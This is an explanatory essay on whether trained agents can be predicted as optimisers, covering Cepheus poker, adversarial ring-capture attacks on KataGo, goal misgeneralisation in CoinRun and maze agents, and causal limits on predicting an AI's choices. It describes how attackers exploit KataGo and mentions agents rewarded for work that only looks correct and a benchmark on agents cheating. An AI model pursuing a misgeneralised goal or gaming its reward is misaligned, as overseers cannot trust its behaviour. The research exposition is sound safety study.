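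A complete poker policy specifies what to do in every situation, and there are far too many such policies to keep a running total of regret for each. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* by using counterfactual regret, which a program can track separately in each situation. The program values an action as if the player had deliberately played to reach that situation, then weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead there. A situation that the player's current policy avoids can therefore still produce regret, and the sum of the regrets from all situations is an upper bound on the regret of the whole policy.

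Cepheus's version of the method also went through the entire game on every pass instead of sampling parts of it. It therefore computed the payoff of every action in every situation, including actions it was not currently choosing. The delivery agent that never tried route A, by contrast, could not learn the reward for taking it.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, prove that regret-matching+ keeps total regret after T rounds to at most

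L × √(A × T)

where A is the number of actions and L is the largest possible difference between the payoffs of two actions in a round. The average regret per round is therefore at most L × √(A / T), which shrinks towards zero. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 2 and A is 3, so average regret is at most 0.35 after a hundred rounds and 0.0035 after a million. The result holds for any sequence of payoffs, so it still applies when the opponent is also learning and keeps changing its policy.

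Low regret leads to low exploitability. Suppose Ann and Bob play many rounds, each ends with an average regret of at most ε, and Ann wins w per round on average. Then no fixed policy could have won Ann more than w + ε per round against the policies Bob used. A fixed policy gets the same average result against all of Bob's policies in turn as against one policy that mixes them in equal shares, so nobody can win more than w + ε per round from that mixture. By the same reasoning, an equal mixture of Ann's policies wins at least w − ε per round against anyone. The value of the game must lie between w − ε and w + ε, so neither mixture has an exploitability above 2ε.

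This argument does not use Ann's first policy. Tammelin and colleagues start all the running totals at zero, but their proof extends easily to a player who starts with a strong habit. If Ann's total for rock starts at 1,000, the limit on her average regret becomes √(1,000² + 12T) / T. After 10,000 rounds this is 0.106, about three times the limit for a player with no habit. After a million rounds it is 0.0036, compared with 0.0035 for a player with no habit. Predicting Ann's early play would require knowing about her fondness for rock, but after a million rounds that fondness hardly affects how exploitable her average policy can be.

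The argument requires two players with opposite interests. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) explains that in games with more players or partly shared interests, low regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which concerns the players' joint behaviour.

### How close Cepheus came

The Alberta team ran 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days and made 1,579 passes through the game. The final policy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per game.

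Bowling and colleagues chose one thousandth of a big blind per hand as the standard for calling the game "essentially solved". They imagine someone who plays the best possible policy against Cepheus for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for a total of about 61 million hands. Luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so an opponent with a true advantage of one thousandth would still have about a one in twenty chance of being behind after all those hands.

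The theorem applies to the average of all the policies used during training, but Cepheus plays the last one. The team also computed an average policy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The evidence that Cepheus is near the optimum is therefore a direct calculation of the most that any opponent could win against it. The theorem explains why a good result was likely, and why one could expect it without knowing how training began.

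Being near an optimum does not determine everything Cepheus does. Bowling and colleagues point out that a game can have several equilibria with different strategies, so a different starting point might conceivably lead to different choices with equally low exploitability. An optimiser model also fails if it assumes the wrong objective. Predicting that Cepheus will win as much as possible from each opponent would be a mistake, because it does not adjust its play to exploit their mistakes. It still beat the strongest fifth of its regular human opponents by 87 thousandths of a big blind per game.

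### Strong results from exploitable programs

Before Cepheus, the same research group had built a series of poker programs, mostly by reducing regret in simplified versions of the game. Each program's exploitability can be compared with what it actually lost to Cepheus, both in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Loss to its worst possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
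| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won almost a quarter of a big blind per game from it. From 2008 to 2009, Hyperborean's results against Cepheus improved while its exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from it, rose by about two thirds. The 2009 version used a technique that allowed a more detailed model of the game but gave up the guarantee on exploitability. The guarantee also applies only to the game on which the program trains, so a policy that is nearly perfect in a simplified game can have serious weaknesses in the full one. Matches against strong opponents would not have revealed these weaknesses, since such opponents do not necessarily play the policy that exploits them.

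### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. But if an opponent beats a program more often than the value of the game allows, the program's exploitability is at least the difference.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. KataGo trains by playing itself, and the network learns to imitate the search's move choices and to predict who wins. KataGo's strength depends partly on the number of "visits", roughly how many positions the search examines before each move.

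In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo and had a new network with random initial settings play against it. The new network learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first the new network would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early versions of KataGo and then faced progressively stronger ones.

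The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer Go scoring rules that KataGo used. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this opponent lost all 1,000 of its games.

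Repeating the attack against the protected version of KataGo produced an opponent that wins by a different method. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, which decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate collapses late, often just one move before the capture.

Training this opponent took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and an earlier version that took 7.6 per cent was nearly as effective. With KataGo set to 4,096 visits per move, where it is already much stronger than the best humans, the opponent won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the protected version and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary one. If the players swap colours evenly, so that the value of the game is zero, winning 97 per cent of games means that KataGo's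 exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

The opponent is nevertheless bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues wanted a program that could beat KataGo despite playing badly, because one that won by being better at Go in general would not have revealed a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else.

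### Why searching further did not correct the error

More search helps KataGo somewhat, since looking ahead could reveal that the ring will die. With a million visits per move, the opponent's win rate fell to 82 per cent, and with ten million it fell to 72 per cent. Both figures come from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could be below 60 or above 80 per cent. A search of ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, and is at least a hundred times as large as the searches another superhuman Go program used in matches against professionals.

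The search does not remove the error because it relies on the same network that makes the error. The network guides which continuations the search explores and estimates who is winning at the end of each one. If it rates a doomed ring as safe, most of the positions the search examines receive the same wrong rating, and averaging more of them does not correct it. The search exposes the error only if it happens to follow a line of play far enough for the network to detect the danger.

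Reaching that point can take a lot of search. Even if only two moves were worth considering at each turn, a complete search 24 moves deep would contain about 17 million final positions, more than KataGo's largest search budget. KataGo's search concentrates on promising moves and can go deeper along a few lines, but the network has to pick the right ones. A human player who recognises that a ring is in danger does not need to search so far.

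### Retraining against the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from ring positions. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, and the original attack gradually stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further against a May 2023 version of the retrained network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

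In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this retraining. A new ring-capturing opponent won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added examples of the latest attacks to the training data, and the researchers trained another opponent, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

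Retraining did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the opponent with the 65 per cent win rate won only 27 per cent of games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues found another attack that did not involve rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and it beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

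To test whether the developer had used too few examples, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to attackers from earlier rounds. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, although its training took only 26 per cent as much computation as the defence. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

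They also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to learn a rule about captured groups that fails for large ones. The researchers trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network without this built-in emphasis on neighbouring points. It reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring-capturing attacker at 65,536 visits. The original type of network is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though some other design might still avoid the weakness.

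No later work from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a repair. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of more than 97 per cent. *CheatBench* (2026) uses a recent release of KataGo as an opponent, but it tests whether other AI agents cheat, so it provides no evidence about the ring attack. It is still unknown whether a newly trained attacker would beat current KataGo networks.

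### What Cepheus's training had that KataGo's lacked

Cepheus's method produces an average policy that provably approaches an equilibrium. Some idealised forms of self-play have similar proofs, as Wang and colleagues note, but KataGo's training does not. Each training step is meant to make KataGo better at beating its current self, which may not make it harder for other opponents to beat.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can keep beating its previous policy without becoming any less exploitable. If it always switches to the best reply to its latest policy, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and its exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible score. Regret-matching+ avoids this because its running totals include information from earlier rounds, and because its guarantee applies to an average over the whole of training.

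KataGo is part of a similar cycle: it beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the specialised attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players, which would make self-play more reliable as a program improved. The attack is good evidence against relying on this. Over the nine rounds of retraining, each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier attackers but remained vulnerable to new variations. It had not forgotten its old defences, so it was probably not just cycling through the same strategies.

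Cepheus also covered far more of its game than KataGo did. It went through every distinct situation more than 1,500 times. KataGo had played about 57 million games by the time of the attack. Even at 300 moves per game, that is only about 17 billion positions out of 10¹⁷², so its network has to evaluate almost every new position by its similarity to positions from those games.

Self-play can also keep missing the same kinds of position. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, a copy of KataGo playing the other side is unlikely to attack it. Few training games then show a ring being captured, so the error persists. Tseng and colleagues suspect something like this, since an opponent with the same strengths and way of choosing moves may discourage exploration. This is the same problem as the delivery agent's, where training never reaches the experience that would correct the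 behaviour.

Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because retraining supplied many examples of rings and new variations of the attack still worked. To a human, these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the network's defence did not generalise from one to the next. Cepheus never has to generalise in this way, since it stores separate numbers for each situation. Wang and colleagues think that far more retraining might eventually make successful attacks impractical to find. If so, the remaining weakness would depend partly on how much training KataGo has had.

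The details of KataGo's own training run seem to matter less than the general method. People have used the ring attack to beat several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which their developers trained separately. Someone who knew that a program had learned Go by this kind of self-play would have good reason to suspect the weakness, even without knowing the order of its games. The stage of training does affect which attacks succeed. An attack that beat the latest KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against a much earlier one.

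### Average and worst-case prediction

A defender of the optimiser model can reply that it still predicts KataGo very well. It correctly predicts that KataGo will win an ordinary game against almost anyone, and this prediction requires no knowledge of neural networks or self-play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work.

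This reply is right about ordinary games. It resembles Friedman's point that the formula for falling bodies can be useful as long as its users know where it works. Nobody knows the optimal move in most Go positions, so the model can't predict exactly what KataGo will play, but it can predict the result. If one opponent in ten thousand used the ring attack and won every time, the attack would make only one prediction in ten thousand wrong.

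The optimiser model badly mispredicted KataGo's worst case, meaning its performance against the opponent that suits it least. Limiting the feasible set to policies that a network can represent does not fix the prediction. Retrained KataGo networks defended well against the original attack, so a better policy was available that the first round of training had not reached.

How opponents are chosen determines which kind of prediction matters. KataGo's past results are a good guide to its future ones when opponents are chosen independently of its weaknesses, but opponents who can study the program first will make its weakest positions come up much more often than before. The researcher who learned the ring attack won after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

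## Two agents whose training did not settle their later choices

KataGo misjudged rings because its training had not corrected the mistake. An agent can also do everything its training rewards and still surprise people afterwards, because different goals, or different beliefs about the world, would have produced the same behaviour in training. A game-playing agent that learned to run past a coin illustrates this problem for goals. A mathematical example involving a hypothetical medical AI shows that differing beliefs can cause the same problem even when everyone knows the goal.

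### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version that gives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent received only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 program-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

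After training, the agent was good at reaching the end of such levels. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. Agents that started training from different random settings behaved the same way.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck on new levels has a capability failure instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward, which earns a high score. The researchers wanted the CoinRun agent to collect the coin and rewarded nothing else, yet the agent scored badly on the reward it had trained on.

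If an optimiser model takes the reward as the agent's objective, it predicts that the agent will go to the coin wherever it is. If the model takes the objective to be getting as far right as possible, it predicts that the agent will run past the coin. Both policies collect the same 10 points on the training levels, so neither the reward nor any recording of the agent's play there could show which objective to assume. This underdetermination is more serious than the problem that a modeller can invent a goal to fit any behaviour, because "reach the coin" and "go right" are both natural guesses that someone could have written down before the test.

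The reward did not favour either goal, so something else about the training must have favoured one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback on progress. The agent doesn't have to recognise a coin to go right. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it for learned goals in general and did not test it separately for CoinRun.

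### Moving the coin in two per cent of training levels

The researchers also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When only 2 per cent of those levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably on the test levels, and larger shares helped further. A policy that always ran right and missed every moved coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of the available reward, but that loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

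This comparison is good evidence that training history matters for prediction. On ordinary levels, an agent trained with no moved coins and one trained with a few both run to the right and collect the coin at the end. An observer can't tell from this play which one is likely to turn aside for a coin in the middle, but can predict it from what was in each agent's training levels. The comparison also shows that pursuing the coin was within the feasible set, since the same kind of network learned to do it.

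An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so the researchers worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin hit it a little more often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

Other experiments suggest that the amount of variety needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Reliance on position was harder to prevent in a maze game in which Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mice still relied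 on location until the region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

An agent in a second maze game also learned the wrong goal, even though that goal and the intended one did not earn exactly the same reward in training. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would have earned nothing in training. This agent had learned something closer to "collect keys, and visit chests sometimes", which had worked well enough when chests were plentiful.

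### Going right or going to the wall

In training, the coin was next to a wall, so a third possible goal was to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going right in all of them.

The test supports "go right" over "reach the wall", but another part of the same system had learned something different. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Someone who inferred the agent's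 goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. Even in this small system, it is hard to identify one stored goal as the agent's objective. Explaining why language models exploit their rewards is hard for a similar reason, and there are more candidate motives.

Still, an observer does not always need the training history. A few levels with a moved coin would have shown that "go to the coin" was wrong, and "go right" correctly predicted what happened at the permeable wall. The optimiser model works well once someone has chosen the right objective. It is hard to know which test to run before the agent meets the new situation outside testing, but the training levels are an obvious place to look for features that always occurred together.

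### The same failure in later work

Since CoinRun, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have proved, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when too few levels penalise pursuing it. If pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's reward on a share α of training levels, and the total reward on each level is scaled to run from 0 to 1, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level scores at most α below the best possible average. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops at some policy within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the policy with the wrong goal.

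For example, if α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the misdirected policy scores at least 0.98 of the best possible score in training, which is within the allowance. If 90 per cent of the situations it meets after training separate the two goals, and pursuing the wrong goal earns almost nothing in those, its score falls to about 0.1. The theorem proves only that this can happen. When 2 per cent of coins were moved in CoinRun training, the small difference in reward did affect what the agent learned, so training was more sensitive to such differences than the example assumes.

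Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. For each policy, a second program looks for the levels with the greatest regret. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores its cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so these levels become common in training. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, standard training led to goal misgeneralisation, while existing regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too. The guarantee depends on having training levels that separate the goals and a correct reward on those levels.

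*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly under an earlier proposal, in which it kept learning on the test levels but received no reward information there. Levels with moved coins show that going right does not always lead to the coin, but not which of the two goals the designers wanted, so any such method has to favour one of them for some other reason.

The evidence is weaker for agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, warns that training on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of work that completes the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone notices. Developers can score an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, but most of the evidence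 for doing so comes from mathematical reasoning and does not show that such scoring would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. CoinRun was easier to study because the researchers could tell exactly which goals each level rewarded, and nobody can be as sure which goals a language model's training rewarded.

### A medical AI whose goal everyone knows

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that knowing an agent's objective is often not enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on its world model. A world model is an agent's account of how the things in its environment affect one another, including what would happen if someone changed one of them. The paper represents it as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of other variables and of hidden factors that vary by chance. An intervention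 replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it believed this model, so the agent does not need to contain anything that looks like these equations.

They also assume that the agent is grounded in its training environment, meaning that its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows from each of its decisions there. In symbols,

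P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

where V stands for all the variables in the environment, P_d(V) is their actual distribution when the agent takes decision d, and the hat marks the agent's own beliefs. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has tried each decision many times and received feedback. It concerns only the environment the agent trained in, and does not guarantee that its beliefs about other conditions are right.

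The Richens and Everitt theorem that Levine describes requires an observer to intervene on the agent's environment. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can predict without intervening, using only behaviour and outcomes from training.

In their example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its objective is to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, written Z, which is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment.

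Hospitals are now considering using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows two world models, A and B, that agree completely about the training environment. Each pair gives the result for treatment 0, then for treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Recovers in training? | Recovers with Z fixed, model A? | Recovers with Z fixed, model B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
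| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | 0.4 have Z = 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so an AI with model A and an AI with model B would both have chosen treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, an AI with model A expects treatment 1 to work much better, while an AI with model B expects treatment 0 to work twice as well as treatment 1. The assumption that the AI would still prefer treatment 1 would hold only for an AI with model A, and no amount of data from training could show which model the AI has.

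The models give the same results for types 1 and 4, because these patients already had Z = 1 and fixing it at 1 changes nothing for them. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. Among patients who had Z = 1 anyway, half recovered with treatment 0 and all recovered with treatment 1. These recovery rates don't settle which model is right, because patients who naturally have that blood pressure may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their recovery, and in this example they do.

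### When an observer can rule out a decision

In the new condition, the preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the AI's expected utility for treatment 1 minus its expected utility for treatment 0. An observer can rule out treatment 0 if this gap is positive in every world model that fits the training data, so the observer only needs to find the lowest value the gap could take across those models.

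Under each treatment, the recoveries already observed among patients who had Z = 1 in training still count. As far as anyone can tell, anywhere from none to all of the other 60 per cent could recover once the second drug fixes their blood pressure. Under treatment 1, 40 per cent of all patients had Z = 1 and recovered, so its expected utility in the new condition lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. Under treatment 0, only 20 per cent did, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8.

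The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 combines its own worst case with the best case for treatment 0. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 does the reverse:

Treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

Treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the first bound, since 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Model A does not quite reach the second, but it would if patients of type 2 also recovered with treatment 1. The data still provide some information, because without them each gap could have been as low as −1.

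Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case, in which the agent may know something about the situation, its context c, before it decides. When an intervention fixes some variables at z, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

r_d / (s_d + m_d) > (r_d* + m_d*) / (s_d* + m_d*)

Here s_d is the share of training cases under decision d in which the new condition occurred together with context c, r_d is that share multiplied by the average utility in those cases, and m_d is the share of cases in which the new condition did not occur. The symbols for d* are defined the same way. The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the new condition, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. The agent will not choose d* if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*. The denominators allow for the possibility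 that the intervention makes context c more common. With no context, s and m sum to 1 for each decision, so both denominators become 1 and the formula reduces to the calculation for the two treatments.

The "only if" half of the theorem matters for the wider dispute because it shows that, when the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, some world models fit the data equally well but lead to different choices. Neither a better analysis of the same behaviour nor more of that behaviour would settle which choice the agent will make.

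Ruling out a decision is easier if the new condition was common in training, because there are then fewer patients about whom the world models can disagree. Let p be the share of training patients with Z = 1, and keep their recovery rates at one half with treatment 0 and 100 per cent with treatment 1. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then

p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

| Share of training patients with Z = 1 | Lowest possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Can the observer rule out treatment 0? |
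|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.40 | No |
| 60% | −0.10 | No |
| 70% | 0.05 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.35 | Yes |

The gap is positive when more than two thirds of the training patients have Z = 1. If the treatments differed less among patients with Z = 1, the share would have to be higher. With recovery rates of 90 and 100 per cent, for instance, it would have to exceed 91 per cent.

### Agents with imperfect beliefs or objectives

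Real agents are unlikely to have perfectly accurate beliefs or always choose the best option. Bellot and colleagues therefore weaken their assumptions one at a time and recalculate the bounds for the medical AI.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding and a known objective | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
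| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The second row allows the AI's probability for any event in training to differ from the true one by up to 0.1. The bounds in this row are estimates from sampling many slightly inaccurate sets of beliefs. The true worst cases are a little lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, because each bound depends on two observed probabilities, and an error of 0.1 can reduce each one that is not already zero. Moderate errors in the AI's beliefs therefore make it somewhat harder to predict, but the observations are still useful.

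Imperfect optimisation has a similarly mild effect. Suppose the AI reliably avoids a treatment only when it expects another to be better by more than some margin λ. The observer must then show that the lowest possible gap exceeds λ instead of zero. If λ is 0.2, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if more than 80 per cent of training patients, instead of two thirds, had Z = 1.

Uncertainty about the objective weakens the observer's predictions much more. In the third row, the AI learned its own proxy for recovery in training, and this may differ from the measured outcome. The observer knows only that when a patient recovers by the measured outcome, the AI counts this as a recovery at least 90 per cent of the time. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.9 times the share of patients who had Z = 1 and recovered with treatment 1, minus 1. That can never be positive,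 however common Z = 1 was in training. One proxy that satisfies the assumption counts every patient who gets treatment 0 as recovered, and an AI with that proxy would have no reason to avoid treatment 0. To rule anything out, the observer would also need an upper limit on how often the AI counts failures as successes. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, the gap could take any value. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in training was in this position.

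The last row concerns a change that the observer cannot describe. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, the training data place no limit on the gap between any two decisions. Partial information can help. In one version of the example, the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, and everyone knows that 90 per cent of them have Z = 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. For patients with Z = 1, the lowest gaps are then no worse than −0.55 and −1. These bounds are not exact, so the AI could be more predictable than they imply.

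Other limits are harder to remove. The observer needs to know what follows from every decision, but an AI that always chose treatment 1 in training would provide no data on treatment 0. The bounds also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops. The theorem would not apply to an AI that follows a rule such as "never choose a treatment with this side effect, whatever the expected benefit".

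### What knowledge of training could add

A training record could show that the agent had already encountered the new condition, even if the observer never saw it do so. Suppose the medical AI had also learned from a trial in which doctors gave the second drug to patients chosen at random. If the AI were grounded in that trial, its beliefs about the drug would match the trial's results, and an observer who had those results could work out which treatment it would choose. Training on only part of the change also helps. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments, each with some of the relevant variables already fixed.

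The observer could also predict the AI's choice if they each knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery. They could then apply the recovery rates of patients with Z = 1 to everyone. The AI would expect half the patients to recover with treatment 0 and all of them with treatment 1, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also tightens the bounds. The observer could not tell from the AI's ordinary behaviour whether it had learned such a fact, but might be able to tell from its training material.

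Even with these additions, the two cases differ greatly. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to change the CoinRun agents' behaviour, while the observer of the medical AI needs the new condition in two thirds of the training data. This is partly because the coins were moved at random, as in a trial. The theorem also allows for every world model that fits the data, however contrived, whereas a neural network tends to learn some patterns more readily than others. An observer who knew those tendencies could use a training record to support predictions that the data alone do not guarantee.

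Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions. They trained small neural networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, the researchers placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

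To predict these preferences from training alone, Brown and Young treat each colour and shape as having a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a target. As a simplified example, suppose the target is 8, all values start at zero and all features gain value equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives 4 to red and 4 to diamond. If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 4 because it is red. Training adds the missing 4 equally to red and cross, so red ends at 6, cross at 2 and diamond at 4. The agent should now prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its latest goal was a cross. If the two stages were reversed, it should prefer the blue cross.

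The full method also lets features gain value at different speeds and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers to describe all 298 agents, each with about 4.8 million parameters. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last stage of training, so earlier goals had a lasting influence. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The method could therefore predict preferences from training history, but it needed data on the preferences of many similar agents to do so.

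It is too early to rely on such predictions for larger systems. Levine writes that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety, which implies that no such theory exists yet. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues, who also used image-processing networks in mazes, trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. An observer who knew exactly how that agent had trained, and who expected shape to matter more than colour, would have wrongly predicted the red line.

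## Language models trained by reward and limited by their earlier training

The CoinRun agents started training with random parameters and had to learn everything from the game. A language model starts reward training from a base model that can already attempt a mathematics problem or write a short program. If we model it as an optimiser with reward as its objective, we expect training to move it towards whichever answers score best. How far it moves depends on how often the base model already produced those answers.

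### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same problem, picking each word or word fragment at random according to the model's current probabilities. The software gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.

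In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, each answer has a weight that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The weight depends on how the answer compares with the others in its group:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

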